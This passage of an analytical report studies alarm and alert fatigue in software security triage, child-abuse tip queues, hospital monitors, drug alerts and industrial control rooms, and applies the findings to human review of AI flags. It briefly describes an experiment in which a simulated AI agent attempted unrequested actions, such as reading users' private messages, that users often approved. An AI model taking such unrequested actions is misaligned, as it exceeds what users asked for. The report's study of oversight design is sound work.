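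Outsiders rarely check whether such rejections are right. After curl rejected one report, the reporter appealed to MITRE, which handles disputes over the public register of software vulnerabilities. MITRE agreed with curl in June 2026. It was the first such dispute since curl gained the authority to register its own vulnerabilities. That is mildly reassuring, but most people probably don't appeal when a project rejects their report.

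Despite the heavy load, the team recognised the most serious report of the year. On 15 September an Anthropic researcher reported a flaw that could let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. The team confirmed it within hours and moved the next release forward by two weeks. The 14 October release fixed it and 21 lesser flaws, as *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (Stenberg, 2026) had announced. The report included a complete working demonstration, which made it much easier to judge than most.

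If the same report had arrived on 1 July, it could have waited more than a month. The team accepted no vulnerability reports in July 2026, except from customers with paid support contracts, so that its members could rest. It deliberately left true flags unopened that month. Stenberg wrote afterwards that the maintainers felt much better and that nobody yet knew whether attackers had benefited, though that would be surprising.

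### Child-abuse tips that police can't use

American investigators describe a queue with higher stakes and much poorer data. In February 2026, officers from a US task force on internet crimes against children testified in New Mexico's trial against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. One agent said that Meta's tips to their department had doubled between 2024 and 2025, according to Newser's *US Child Abuse Investigators* (2026). Briefly's *Meta's AI sending 'junk' tips to DoJ, US child abuse investigators say* quotes an investigator who said that Meta sent thousands of tips a month, many of them "just kind of junk".

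The investigators complained about two kinds of tip. Some described nothing criminal. Others suggested that a crime might have happened, but the crucial images, videos or text were missing or blacked out, so an investigator could correctly suspect abuse and still lack the evidence to build a case. Hiring more investigators or training them better wouldn't fix this second problem, because the evidence has to come from the company.

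Like developers of clinical software, platforms have a reason to send too many alerts. They risk public blame if they fail to report abuse, while the police have to deal with any useless reports.

The testimony is credible evidence that useless tips take up investigators' time. It does not show what share of the tips were useless, how many investigators were available to read them or how many good tips went unread. The officers were also testifying in a lawsuit against Meta, where the worst examples were the most relevant. A department could learn more by having experienced investigators work through a random sample of a few hundred tips, including those that staff had set aside.

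### The account that OpenAI did not refer

OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge suspect's account in June 2025 differs from all these cases because many people looked at the flag. Decoder.ca's *OpenAI Debated Police Warning in Tumbler Ridge* (2026) reports that about a dozen employees discussed whether to warn the police, and some wanted to. The user had described several scenarios involving gun violence, and some employees thought they showed an intention to commit real violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Peak's *OpenAI under fire for not reporting Tumbler Ridge shooter*. The Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the company contacted the police only after the attack.

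The employees who wanted to call the police took the flag seriously, and the failure in their case was that it was not escalated. Anyone who thought the user was harmless misjudged the case, at least in hindsight. The company said the account did not meet its threshold for a referral. That is consistent with either view of the user, because a company can recognise that someone might be dangerous and still have a rule against reporting people on a mere possibility.

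A looser rule sends more uncertain cases to the police. Suppose 1,000 accounts look about as worrying as this one did, and one of the users will commit an attack. If OpenAI refers none of them, it fails to warn the police about the attacker. If it refers them all, the police receive one true warning and 999 false ones, and they may come to regard OpenAI's referrals the way investigators regard Meta's tips. OpenAI may have good grounds for its new criteria, but their effect on safety depends on what the police do with the extra referrals.

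The public record doesn't include the figures needed to judge the old rule. OpenAI has not said how many accounts its systems flagged in June 2025 or how many people reviewed them. There is also no public count of similar users whom the company decided not to report and who never hurt anyone. It is uncertain whether the police could have prevented an attack eight months later.

### Why cases and vendor surveys can't give a rate

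A case like Target's or OpenAI's shows one way a true flag can fail, which is useful to anyone designing a review process, but it doesn't show how often this happens. When a referral prevents an attack, there may be nothing to report. If OpenAI had flagged 100 users who were planning attacks and referred 99 of them, the public would have learned about the one it didn't refer, just as it would have if the company had flagged only two and referred one.

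Known cases also give a distorted picture of which failures are most common. A flag that a dozen people discussed leaves emails and witnesses, while one that nobody opened may go unnoticed until someone searches the logs after a disaster. If the harm never comes to light, nobody searches. Unopened flags could therefore be much more common than news reports and lawsuits suggest.

Companies that sell security software often publish surveys about ignored alerts, but these are weak evidence. *AI Threats and Alert Fatigue Challenge Cybersecurity Teams* (Maundrill, 2026) describes one in which the company Filigran questioned 168 people at a trade fair. When asked what wasted the most time, 26% chose false positives and low-priority alerts. These are the opinions of people who happened to attend the fair, and they don't measure how many attacks anyone missed. Dark Reading's *SOC Teams* reports that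 practitioners surveyed by the security company Vectra said false alarms were letting real threats through. They may be right, but analysts can't count the attacks they never noticed. The sellers also benefit if buyers believe their current tools produce too many unhelpful alerts.

Even an exact count of ignored alerts would have the same limits as an override rate. At the Illinois centre, a team with perfect judgement could have ignored more than 99.99% of the alerts without missing a known attack. Surveys also rarely make clear what respondents count as a false alert. The SC Media column cites figures that 43% of security teams consider more than 40% of their cloud alerts false. The other 57% must then believe that at least 60% of their alerts are true. This is plausible if they count as true every alert that correctly matches a rule, including one for each folding table sold, but not if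 they count only real attacks.

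## Trials of fewer, better or ranked alerts

The most direct way to test whether false alarms weaken people's responses is to remove them and see whether staff answer more of the true alarms that remain. In the clearest success, a randomised trial in intensive care, patients received fewer high-risk drug combinations after the software began to warn only about those. In a laboratory experiment, people also missed fewer faults when the alarm had a higher threshold, even though the system itself flagged fewer of them. Most hospital projects showed that wards became quieter, but they only counted alarms or surveyed staff, so they can't show whether anyone responded better.

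Removing false alarms can raise the average response rate and lower the override rate even if staff treat each kind of alarm exactly as before, so neither result alone shows that their behavior changed.

### Quieter monitors

*Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service* (Sowan, Gomez and colleagues, 2016) describes a pilot project in a 20-bed intensive care unit. The unit changed its monitors' default settings, switched off ten kinds of alarm and briefly trained its 39 nurses. *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates* (Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues, 2018) reports a test of software that shows a notice when the same alarm keeps sounding and lets the nurse adjust its limits.

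*Safety Huddle Intervention for Reducing Physiologic Monitor Alarms* (Bonafide, Localio and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial on eight wards at a children's hospital. The researchers paired the wards and tossed a coin to decide which ward in each pair would get the intervention. At daily safety meetings on those four wards, staff looked at the patients with the most alarms and agreed on changes, such as wider heart-rate limits.

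Two other teams observed how staff responded. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, Yousefinya, Torabizadeh and colleagues (2021) gave 60 intensive care nurses in Iran six four-hour workshops on preventing and handling alarms. In *Improving nurses' alarm-management performance with a behavioral reminder*, Topçu, Kiymaç Sari and colleagues (2026) put a laminated checklist under each monitor in one Istanbul unit for 15 days. They compared 62 nurses there with 53 in three units without the checklist.

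| Study | Design | Change in alarms | Responses or opinions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sowan and colleagues | One unit, before and after | 87.9 to 59.2 per patient per day | Little change in nurses' attitudes |
| Ruppel and colleagues | One unit, before and after | 3.82 to 3.64 per bed per hour, for the types the software covers | Fewer nurses reported that someone had ignored an important alarm |
| Bonafide and colleagues | Eight wards, randomised | 2 fewer per patient per day than on control wards, not significant | No data |
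| Yousefinya and colleagues | One unit, before and after | 694 to 522 in 100 hours | Staff answered 57% of alarms before, 66% after |
| Topçu and colleagues | Four units, not randomised | Repeats of medium-priority alarms: 15.3 to 13.8 | Response time to those alarms: 35.5 to 30.1 seconds |

The alarm rate in Sowan's unit fell by a third, but two-thirds of that drop came from switching off two kinds of alarm for extra heartbeats. Blood-pressure and oxygen alarms, which made up over half the total, fell by less than a tenth. Nurses still heard an alarm from each patient every 24 minutes on average. Among the 24 nurses who completed the survey both times, no answer gained or lost more than six people. Sowan and colleagues conclude that new defaults and brief training are not enough. The unit had also moved to a new building with new monitors a few months earlier, and nurses complained that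 the monitors were hard to use. Nobody measured how nurses responded to alarms, so they may have become quicker to answer true alarms without feeling less tired of alarms.

In Ruppel's unit, by contrast, targeted alarms fell by only 4.7%, or about four per bed per day, yet nurses reported spending less time on unimportant alarms. They may have reported this because they liked having more control or expected the new software to help. Philips, which makes the software, employed some of the researchers. In these two units, at least, nurses' opinions were a poor guide to how much the number of alarms had fallen.

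The safety meetings did reduce alarms for the patients staff discussed. Those patients had 135 fewer alarms over the next day, compared with 38 fewer for similar patients whom staff did not discuss. The drop in the second group shows that the noisiest patients' alarms tend to fall anyway, so a before-and-after comparison of such patients is misleading. But staff discussed fewer than one patient per ward per day. On a ward of about 17 patients, a net reduction of 97 alarms for one patient averages roughly 5 per patient, too few for the trial to detect reliably. Bonafide and colleagues found no emergency caused by the changes, but they did not measure whether nurses on the quieter wards responded sooner.

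Other projects have cut nonactionable alarms by more. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management*, a review, describes one that adjusted heart-rate and breathing limits by 15% and had 43% fewer of these alarms without compromising patients' safety. Such projects seldom include enough emergencies to detect a small increase in missed ones.

### When researchers watched the response

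After the workshops in Yousefinya's study, false alarms fell by 54% and precision rose from about 20% to 51%. The share of alarms that nurses answered rose from 43% to 62%, but much of that increase came from nurses answering alarms that assistants and other staff had previously answered. The share that anyone answered rose by only nine percentage points.

Even that nine-point increase may not reflect a change in behaviour. If staff had answered 82% of true alarms and 51% of false ones in both periods, the change in precision alone would have produced the increase. Yousefinya and colleagues do not report responses to true and false alarms separately, so their data can't rule this out. True alarms also nearly doubled over the same number of hours, which suggests that the patients or the alarm limits differed between the two periods.

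In Istanbul, response times fell by 15% to 23%, while low- and medium-priority alarms repeated only 8% to 10% less often. That reduction seems too small to explain the faster responses. The checklist, along with occasional prompting from the charge nurses who supervise the shift, may have changed the unit's norms more than its alarms by reminding nurses that alarms mattered.

The comparison with the other Istanbul units is weak, however. Their average response time to medium-priority alarms was 56.5 seconds in both periods, with an identical spread, and the average number of repeats also matched to two decimal places. Results from two separate days of observation would almost never match this closely. The study also covers only 15 days of use, and nurses may later stop noticing the laminated card, as they do with alarms.

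### Fewer drug alerts

The strongest trial of fewer, better alerts took place in nine Dutch intensive care units. Bakker, Klopotowska and colleagues, in *The effect of computerised decision support alerts tailored to intensive care* (2024), switched the units at different times, in random order, to software that warned only about high-risk drug interactions, and compared units that had switched with units that had not. Among 9,887 patients, those in units with the new alerts received 26.2 high-risk combinations per 1,000 drug administrations, compared with 35.6 for the others. That is a 26% reduction, which shrank to 12% (95% interval 5% to 18%) after adjusting for differences between units and patients.

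This trial measured the drugs that patients received, which is much better evidence than how often doctors accept alerts, because a doctor who cancels an order to clear an alert and then re-enters it would not improve the result. According to Healthcare Purchasing News' *Tailored Computerized Decision Support Systems Improve Outcomes for ICU Patients, Study Suggests* (2024), doctors also monitored patients better when they could not avoid a risky drug combination, and patients spent less time in intensive care.

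The trial doesn't show whether removing noise caused the improvement. Only five of the nine units had used interaction alerts before. In the other four, the intervention added alerts, and doctors may have changed prescriptions because they now had a warning. If the five units with earlier alerts improved as much as the other four, reduced alert fatigue would be a more convincing explanation.

A hospital in Baltimore made a purer test by removing alerts without adding any. *The Effect of Eliminating Intermediate Severity Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts* (2019) compares five months before and after the hospital limited its interaction alerts to severe ones. The share of medication orders that set off any alert fell from 25.6% to 16.0%. To see which alert a prescriber was responding to, the researchers looked at orders with a single alert:

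| Type of alert | Accepted before | Accepted after |
|---|---|---|
| Drug interaction | 398 of 19,217 (2.1%) | 175 of 4,461 (3.9%) |
| Duplicate drug | 1,429 of 18,544 (7.7%) | 1,799 of 23,290 (7.7%) |
| Drug allergy | 486 of 2,274 (21.4%) | 394 of 2,199 (17.9%) |

Acceptance of interaction alerts nearly doubled, but this could have happened even if no prescriber responded to alerts differently. If prescribers had always accepted 3.9% of severe alerts and 1.5% of intermediate ones, removing the intermediate alerts would have produced the same increase. The researchers could not separate severe from intermediate alerts in the earlier data, and they acknowledge that acceptance of severe alerts may not have changed.

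The other two rows are a better test of alert fatigue, because the hospital left those alerts as they were. Prescribers who were less tired of alerts should have accepted more of them, but acceptance of duplicate-drug alerts stayed the same and acceptance of allergy alerts fell. The test is imperfect because the later count includes some orders that would have been excluded before the change, when they would also have set off an interaction alert. One order in six still set off an alert, which may have been too many for prescribers to notice an improvement. But the result agrees with two earlier studies, in which removing alerts left the acceptance rate unchanged.

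After the change, prescribers cancelled 223 fewer orders in response to single interaction alerts. Some of those 223 cancellations had probably protected a patient, but the study didn't measure harm, so it can't show whether the hospital lost anything useful by removing the alerts.

### Ranking alerts by severity

A hospital that is reluctant to delete alerts can rank them instead. *Tiering drug-drug interaction alerts by severity increases compliance rates* (Paterno, Maviglia and colleagues, 2009) compared two academic hospitals that used the same service to detect drug interactions, only one of which displayed alerts differently according to severity. Across 71,350 alerts, prescribers complied with 29% at the hospital with ranked alerts and 10% at the other.

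Prescribers complied with 100% of the most severe alerts at the hospital that ranked alerts and 34% at the hospital that didn't. Most of this difference could be due to the software, because the first hospital used hard stops for these alerts, which prevent the prescriber from going ahead. A hard stop guarantees compliance even if the prescriber disagrees, so it also blocks justified orders. The moderately severe alerts are more informative about behaviour. Prescribers complied with 29% of them at the first hospital and 10% at the second. But the hospitals may have differed in other ways, such as the patients they treated and what their staff expected of one another.

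Labelling an alert as severe is not enough to make prescribers act on it. At a large teaching hospital, prescribers overrode 88.2% of 38,409 alerts for "very severe" drug interactions, according to *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system*. Almost half of these alerts were for the same combination of two kinds of blood thinner. The software searched too wide a time window and ignored facts about the patient, such as electrocardiograms that would have shown whether the danger was real.

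The prescribers may have been right to override most of these alerts. Pharmacists who reviewed overrides recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. If those cases were typical and each recommendation marks a missed problem, prescribers missed about 3 actionable alerts in every 100 and accepted about 12. Their response probability for actionable alerts could then have been as high as 81%. Severity describes how bad a harm would be if it happened, and this hospital's top severity category evidently included many alerts for unlikely harms.

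### Alerts that state how likely they are to be true

A likelihood alarm uses two or more thresholds to show how likely it is that a problem is real. In the simulated chemical plant that Manzey used, one alarm system showed a red light when a container was probably faulty and an amber light when it was possibly faulty. Sixty people worked with either this system or an ordinary one that showed red for every alert. Both systems flagged the same 68 of every 100 containers. The ranked system divided them into 16 red alerts, 14 of which were true, and 52 amber alerts, most of which were false.

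When people could not check the containers, they acted on about 67% of the ordinary system's alerts. With the ranked system, they acted on 99% of alarms and 31% of warnings, and they made fewer wrong decisions overall.

The ranking probably didn't help people catch more faults, however. The system's settings imply that about 15 of the 52 warnings were true, compared with 14 true alarms. If people acted on true and false warnings equally often, they responded to about 64% of all true alerts with the ranked system and 67% with the ordinary one. Their needless responses fell by about half, but the cry-wolf effect had moved from the alarms to the warnings, which included about half of the true cases.

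Ranking worked better when people could check a container before acting. They accepted most red alarms without checking but still checked 92% of the amber warnings. They made about as few mistakes as people with the ordinary system and had more time for their other task. The equivalent for a queue of AI flags would be to act at once on the most certain flags and investigate the rest, which only helps if reviewers do investigate them.

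A second experiment in the same simulated plant compared likelihood alarms with raising the threshold. Participants could not check the containers, 30% of which were faulty. One ordinary system had a low threshold and 43% precision, and another had a higher threshold and 69% precision. Two other systems kept the low threshold but sorted their alerts into two or three levels.

People missed the fewest faults with the higher threshold. Judging by the settings, it flagged only about 22 of every 30 faults, while the lower threshold flagged about 29. But people responded to practically every alarm at the higher threshold, while most people with the lower one responded to only some. They would have had to respond to about three-quarters of their alarms to catch as many faults. Sorting the alerts did not significantly reduce misses. Of the 14 people who had three levels of alert, 10 ignored nearly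 all the lowest-level alerts, although 18% of those were true.

These results support stricter thresholds, but only when people have no information besides the alarm. Misses and needless responses also counted equally in this experiment. If a miss were 50 times as bad, the eight faults that the stricter system never flagged would matter far more than the extra false alarms. Training, a second reviewer or a quieter day can help people act on an alert they would otherwise ignore, but these don't help with a case that the system never flags unless someone also reviews unflagged cases.

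Ranking alerts can have the same effect as raising the threshold, even if nobody chose to raise it. Suppose System A's flags were sorted into two levels. Under the bell-curve assumption, the top level would contain 7 true flags and 10 false ones, and the lower level 2 true flags and about 90 false ones. A reviewer who ignored the lower level would catch at most 7 of the 10 harmful cases, the same as if the designer had deleted that level, but the organisation's records would still show that the system had flagged 9.

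### Rules that users write for an AI agent

Users of AI agents can reduce approval prompts by deciding some questions in advance. In Yan's experiment, one group was asked to approve every action, and another had an AI model screen the actions first. A third group of 35 people set their own rules before the simulated day began. For each of four categories (spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information), they chose whether the assistant could always act, had to ask, or could never act.

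| Group | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18.0 | 60% | 142 seconds |
| AI model screened actions first | 10.0 | 54% | 120 seconds |
| Wrote their own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 129 seconds |

People who wrote rules received 39% fewer prompts than those who approved everything, but they blocked about 20 percentage points less of the unrequested activity (95% interval 8 to 32). The smaller gap between them and the group with AI screening could be due to chance. The rule writers did not reliably save time. Answering prompts took them about 98 seconds instead of 142, but writing the rules took about 31 seconds. The saving would grow over a longer period, since people would not have to write the rules again each day.

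Of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in this group, only 15 ran automatically under an "always" rule. People approved the other 133 themselves. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions, compared with 40% in the group that saw every action.

Alert load and precision don't easily explain this. The rule-writers had fewer prompts, and 52% of those prompts concerned unrequested actions, compared with 39% for people who approved everything. Both differences should have made them more careful. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't collect the reasons for their approvals. People in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

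The comparison is not perfectly random, because Yan later recruited extra people only for the group with rules. Among people who joined before that, the gap was slightly larger, at 25 points, though only 16 of them had written rules. The simulated day also had no real consequences.

A rule of "never" for reading private information would have stopped both actions in that category without blocking anything the task required, because both went beyond the user's request. Only 10 of the 35 people chose that rule. Another 23 chose "ask", and they agreed 70% of the time when the assistant asked to read their bank transactions or private messages.

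## How industrial safety analysis credits a human response to an alarm

A trial can compare how people respond to alerts before and after a change, but engineers who assess a nuclear or chemical plant need to estimate how reliably an operator will respond before any accident has happened. They have made numerical estimates of this since the 1970s. Control-room operators complained, as nurses do, about too many alarms and too many false ones, but the estimates mostly reflect how many alarms sound and rarely how many are false.

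### How THERP counts competing alarms

The best-known method is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. The *Handbook of Human Reliability Analysis With Emphasis on Nuclear Power Plant Applications* (Swain and Guttmann, 1980) set it out in a draft for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and the final version followed in 1983. The control rooms it describes had 400 to 750 alarm lights per reactor. When a reading left its set range, a horn sounded and a labelled light blinked. The operator silenced the horn, found the light, stopped the blinking and read the label. The light then stayed on until someone fixed the fault, and usually 20 or more other lights that needed no immediate action were also on.

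If only one alarm sounds, Swain and Guttmann put the chance that the operator fails to respond at 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. If several sound close together, the chance of failure rises with each alarm the operator turns to, from 0.001 for the second to 0.002 for the third and 0.004 for the fourth. It keeps doubling until it reaches about 0.25 for the tenth alarm, and it stays there for every later one.

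An analyst usually can't know which alarm the operator will turn to first, so the draft's table gives the average probability. For ten alarms, the individual probabilities add up to 0.51, which makes the average about 5%.

| Alarms sounding close together | Chance of no response to any given one | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.005% to 0.1% |
| 2 | 0.06% | 0.006% to 0.6% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.03% to 3% |
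| 10 | 5% | 0.5% to 50% |
| 16–20 | 15% | 1.5% to 99.9% |
| More than 40 | 25% | 2.5% to 99.9% |

Several alarms count as one if operators treat them as a single event.

Silencing an alarm makes it much easier to forget. If something interrupts an operator who has just silenced an alarm, Swain and Guttmann estimate a 1 in 1,000 chance that the operator will fail to return to it within a minute of the interruption ending. If that minute passes without a return, they estimate only a 5% chance that the operator will notice the steady light each time they look at the panel. With four hourly looks left in the shift, the chance of noticing it before going home is 19%. They suggested that the light should start blinking again if nobody has dealt with the fault. A queue of AI flags could similarly mark a flag as unread again if the person who opened it has not reached a decision.

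### Judgement behind the numbers

Swain and Guttmann had no data for the figure of 1 in 10,000. They had learned from interviews only that operators occasionally forgot an alarm after silencing it, and they call the whole model speculative. They doubled the failure probability with each additional alarm, instead of multiplying it by ten, because they expected several alarms at once to make an operator more alert. They capped it at 25%, the failure probability they assumed for people under high stress.

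The ceiling looks too optimistic for a serious accident. At the Milford Haven refinery in Wales, 275 alarms sounded in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994, according to *Saved by the Bell* (2009), a paper by the safety consultancy exida. To miss only a quarter of them, operators would have had to handle about 206 alarms, or one every three seconds. Grouping related alarms would reduce the count, but hardly enough to make that pace realistic. *Alarm Processing Methods* (2003), a report from EPRI, the US electricity industry's research institute, describes hundreds of alarms within minutes of a major upset at a nuclear plant, which operators typically have to ignore at first.

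Swain and Guttmann thought their numbers were good enough to compare designs within a plant and to make rough comparisons between plants. A designer could reasonably use the table to argue for 5 simultaneous alarms instead of 15, but not to promise that operators will miss only one alarm in 10,000.

Swain and Guttmann list false alarms among the most important influences on an operator's response. In an earlier industry review, operators had estimated that 15% to 50% of their alarms were false, and Swain and Guttmann expected this to produce a cry-wolf effect. They wrote that frequent false alarms could raise the 1-in-10,000 figure by a factor of ten or more, but the table makes no adjustment for them. They had no data from alarm panels and relied on research about guard duty.

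During calibration, technicians may set off the same alarm repeatedly, and some operators become annoyed and start silencing alarms without checking the label. Swain and Guttmann estimated the chance of missing a real alarm at such times as 1 in 1,000, ten times the usual figure.

Even a hundredfold increase would raise the failure probability to only 1%, whereas 86% of Anthropic's testers approved a dangerous command. Much of this gap comes from how THERP defines a response. An operator who notices an alarm and decides to do nothing has responded, even if the decision is wrong. By that definition, all of Anthropic's testers responded to the prompt. Swain and Guttmann estimate the chance of misreading an alarm label separately, at 1 in 1,000. They give no number for errors of judgement, because they had too few reported cases.

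### False alarms in later methods

HEART, the Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique, dates from 1985 and works in any industry. The analyst picks one of nine general types of task, each with a basic failure probability, and then adjusts that probability for up to 38 conditions that make errors more likely. For example, unfamiliarity with the task can multiply the probability by about 17, and a low signal-to-noise ratio can multiply it by up to 10 in the original list.

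The analyst also judges how far each condition applies, on a scale from 0 to 1, and multiplies the basic probability by

(maximum multiplier − 1) × extent + 1

Suppose a task has a basic failure probability of 2% and the analyst judges that the signal-to-noise condition applies at half strength. The multiplier is 9 × 0.5 + 1 = 5.5, which raises the failure probability to 11%. A history of false alarms can therefore affect the HEART estimate indirectly, if the analyst counts false alarms as noise. Two analysts who know that 92% of a detector's alarms are false could still disagree about how strongly the condition applies.

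Bell and Williams (2016), in *Consolidation of the HEART Human Reliability Assessment Principles*, checked the list against about 25,000 papers and other sources, of which 180 papers met their criteria. They revised six conditions and left the other 32 unchanged, including the signal-to-noise ratio. This is only modest support for the multiplier of 10, because they kept a condition if new evidence supported it or if they found nothing to challenge it. They also used only studies that counted errors, which excludes research that measured response times, such as the studies of nurses responding to bedside monitors.

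SPAR-H, another method for nuclear plants, has fewer adjustments. Boring and Blackman describe how it starts from fixed error rates for mental tasks and physical actions and multiplies them by ratings for eight performance-shaping factors, including available time, stress, complexity, training and ergonomics. False alarms are not one of the factors, so an analyst could account for them only indirectly, for example by rating the alarm system's ergonomics as poor, which multiplies the failure probability by 10. An analyst who thinks of ergonomics as the layout of screens and buttons might make no adjustment.

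*Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, by Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra (2022), describes the NRC's more recent method. The method separates detecting a problem from understanding it and deciding what to do, which fits the review of AI flags better than THERP's single response. One of its main factors is how complete and reliable the operator's information is, so a history of false alarms can enter the analysis at least indirectly, as unreliable information. Interruptions and competing tasks are a separate factor.

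The NRC has published a collection of human error data from the research literature for this family of methods, so analysts now have more data than Swain and Guttmann had. The method for combining the factors is less settled. The NRC paid Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) to evaluate the technical basis for the form of the IDHEAS-ECA calculation.

### The tenfold credit

Chemical plants often use a simpler calculation called layer of protection analysis. The analyst estimates how often something will go wrong and multiplies this by the probability that each safeguard fails. In exida's example, a plant loses its cooling water once every two years. The design of the process fails to contain the problem 1% of the time, the operator fails to respond correctly to the alarm 20% of the time, and the pressure relief valve fails 7% of the time. The material that escapes then ignites 30%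 of the time. The expected number of fires per year is

0.5 × 0.01 × 0.2 × 0.07 × 0.3 = 0.000021

This is one fire in about 48,000 years. The answer depends heavily on how much credit the analyst gives the operator:

| Credit for the operator's response | Failure probability | One fire in about |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9,500 years |
| exida's example | 0.2 | 48,000 years |
| Tenfold | 0.1 | 95,000 years |
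| Hundredfold | 0.01 | 950,000 years |

Safety analysts usually assume that an operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by at most a factor of ten, which means the operator responds correctly 90% of the time. In *Getting the most from your safety alarms*, Fialkowski, Garcia and Sands trace the corresponding failure probability of 0.1 to guidance in IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in the process industries. The same guidance lists a failure probability of 0.5 to 1 for people under stress. Operators will often be under stress when an alarm signals a dangerous upset, so 90% may be too high for the alarms that matter most.

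The limit also depends on the plant's ordinary control system, which displays most alarms. IEC 61511 restricts how reliable an analyst may assume that system to be. Fialkowski and colleagues explain that this limits the credit for any alarm the system displays to roughly a tenfold reduction in risk. Even a perfect operator would not raise the limit, because operators can't respond to an alarm the system fails to display.

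exida gives a list of conditions for the 90% figure. The operator must have clear signs that a shutdown is necessary, training in the right response and more than 20 minutes to carry it out, and must always be monitoring the process. If any condition is missing, exida allows no credit. It allows 99% if staff also practise the response until it is automatic, but says few plants achieve this. These percentages are conventions for well-run plants, and no one derived them by counting how many alarms operators missed.

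The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates hazardous sites in the UK. Its *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions in the Chemical, Oil & Gas* calls for more documentation, training, maintenance and testing for an alarm credited with reducing risk by up to tenfold than for an ordinary alarm. A company that wants credit for more than a tenfold reduction must follow IEC 61511 and treat the alarm and the response as a safety instrumented system, the category that includes automatic shutdowns. The system includes the sensor, the alarm display, the operator and the valve or switch the operator uses. HSE does not tell companies how reliable to assume the operator is, and it warns that methods for estimating this, such as HEART, require expertise and are open to user error.

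Because the credit covers the whole chain, the operator has to be more than 90% reliable for the response to earn tenfold credit. Suppose the sensor works 97% of the time when needed, the operator responds correctly 95% of the time and the valve works 98% of the time. All three succeed about 90% of the time. Logerot adds in *Operator Response to Alarm Is an IPL, Now What?* that someone may have disabled the alarm, and that some responses need two people. If each person is 95% reliable, both respond correctly only about 90% of the time, before counting equipment failures. The response to Target's alarm in 2013 likewise depended on staff in two cities.

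*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013), based on a survey of more than 200 safety practitioners, reports that some companies give alarms no credit, while others credit them with reducing risk by up to a factor of 100. In exida's example, going from no credit to the maximum would change the estimate from one fire in 9,500 years to one in 950,000. Companies have a financial reason to give more credit, because relying more on the operator lowers the reliability they need from automatic shutdown systems, and less reliable systems cost less to build and test.

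False alarms can cancel the credit for an operator's response. Fialkowski and colleagues write that as the share of false alarms rises from zero towards 50%, the operator loses confidence and the response falls towards zero. They give no data, and other evidence suggests their claim is too pessimistic for people who can check an alarm. Air traffic controllers kept responding well even though 45% of conflict alerts were false, and Manzey's participants checked almost every alarm when 90% were false. The claim is more plausible for an operator who has no second instrument to check, or no time to check it.

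### Alarm rates as targets

Two industry documents set limits on alarm load. ISA-18.2 is a standard from the International Society of Automation, and EEMUA 191 is a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users' Association. They rate a long-term average for one operator as follows:

| Average rate | Alarms per hour | ISA-18.2 | EEMUA 191 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One per 10 minutes | 6 | Very likely acceptable | Very likely acceptable if below this |
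| One per 5 minutes | 12 | Maximum manageable | Manageable |
| One per 2 minutes | 30 | Above the maximum | Probably too demanding |
| More than one per minute | Over 60 | Above the maximum | Very likely unacceptable |

Averages can hide short bursts. An operator who gets no alarms for 23 hours and 144 in the last hour has an average of six per hour, which looks acceptable. ISA-18.2 therefore also sets a target that fewer than 1% of ten-minute periods have more than ten alarms. If the 144 alarms arrive evenly over that hour, all six of its ten-minute periods exceed ten alarms, which is about 4% of the periods in the day and well above the 1% target.

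These limits are performance targets for plant managers. Fialkowski and colleagues explain that the limits allow time for the operator to notice an alarm, find the relevant data, work out the cause, act, and check whether the action worked. The targets don't show what share of alarms operators miss at 6, 12 or 30 an hour. The burst limit of ten alarms matches the number at which Swain and Guttmann's failure probability reaches its ceiling, but Swain and Guttmann chose that number by judgement, so the match is not evidence that performance changes sharply at ten alarms.

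Fialkowski and colleagues nevertheless use the targets to decide how much credit to give an alarm. If alarms average more than 12 an hour, or bursts take up more than 5% of the time, they suggest that the response may deserve no credit. They say the same of plants that don't monitor their alarms. Applied literally, these limits could credit an operator who gets 11 alarms an hour with a 90% response probability and one who gets 13 with zero. Real performance probably declines more gradually, but a strict cut-off stops managers from claiming credit for an overloaded operator.

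The hourly limits don't transfer directly to AI flags, because control-room operators answer alarms while they run the plant, whereas some reviewers only judge flags. A full-time reviewer who needs one minute per flag could comfortably handle the ISA-18.2 maximum of 12 an hour, but one who needs ten minutes would fall behind at seven. At the security centre in Illinois, each analyst's share was about 190 alerts per working hour, 16 times that maximum.

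### Where AI flags differ from plant alarms

An alarm label identifies the abnormal reading for a plant operator, and a good procedure lists the likely causes and the corrective action. A person reviewing a flagged conversation has to work out whether there is a problem at all, then choose among responses that may each do harm. Under exida's main rule, every alarm must require a response, so engineers are supposed to remove alarms that are correct but call for no action. A large share of the Illinois queue is correctly detected but harmless activity, which would fail this rule.

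THERP's figures for checking other people's work fit this kind of review better than its alarm model does. Swain and Guttmann estimate that a checker misses an error 10% of the time with a checklist or written procedure and 20% of the time (range 10% to 90%) without one. These estimates also come from plant work, where the checker usually knows what a correct result looks like.

Plant operators also train for specific alarms. An organisation could train its reviewers in the same way for AI flags with an obvious right answer, such as an agent's request to delete a live database. Practice would help less with an ambiguous threat in a conversation, because reviewers might disagree about the right response even in training.

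A reactor has hundreds of alarms, but they are fixed and labelled, so operators can learn which ones are usually false. An AI detector may put very different cases under one label, such as "possible misuse". Its reviewers then learn only how often the label is right overall. If it is usually wrong, they may also doubt the few cases where the detector has strong evidence.

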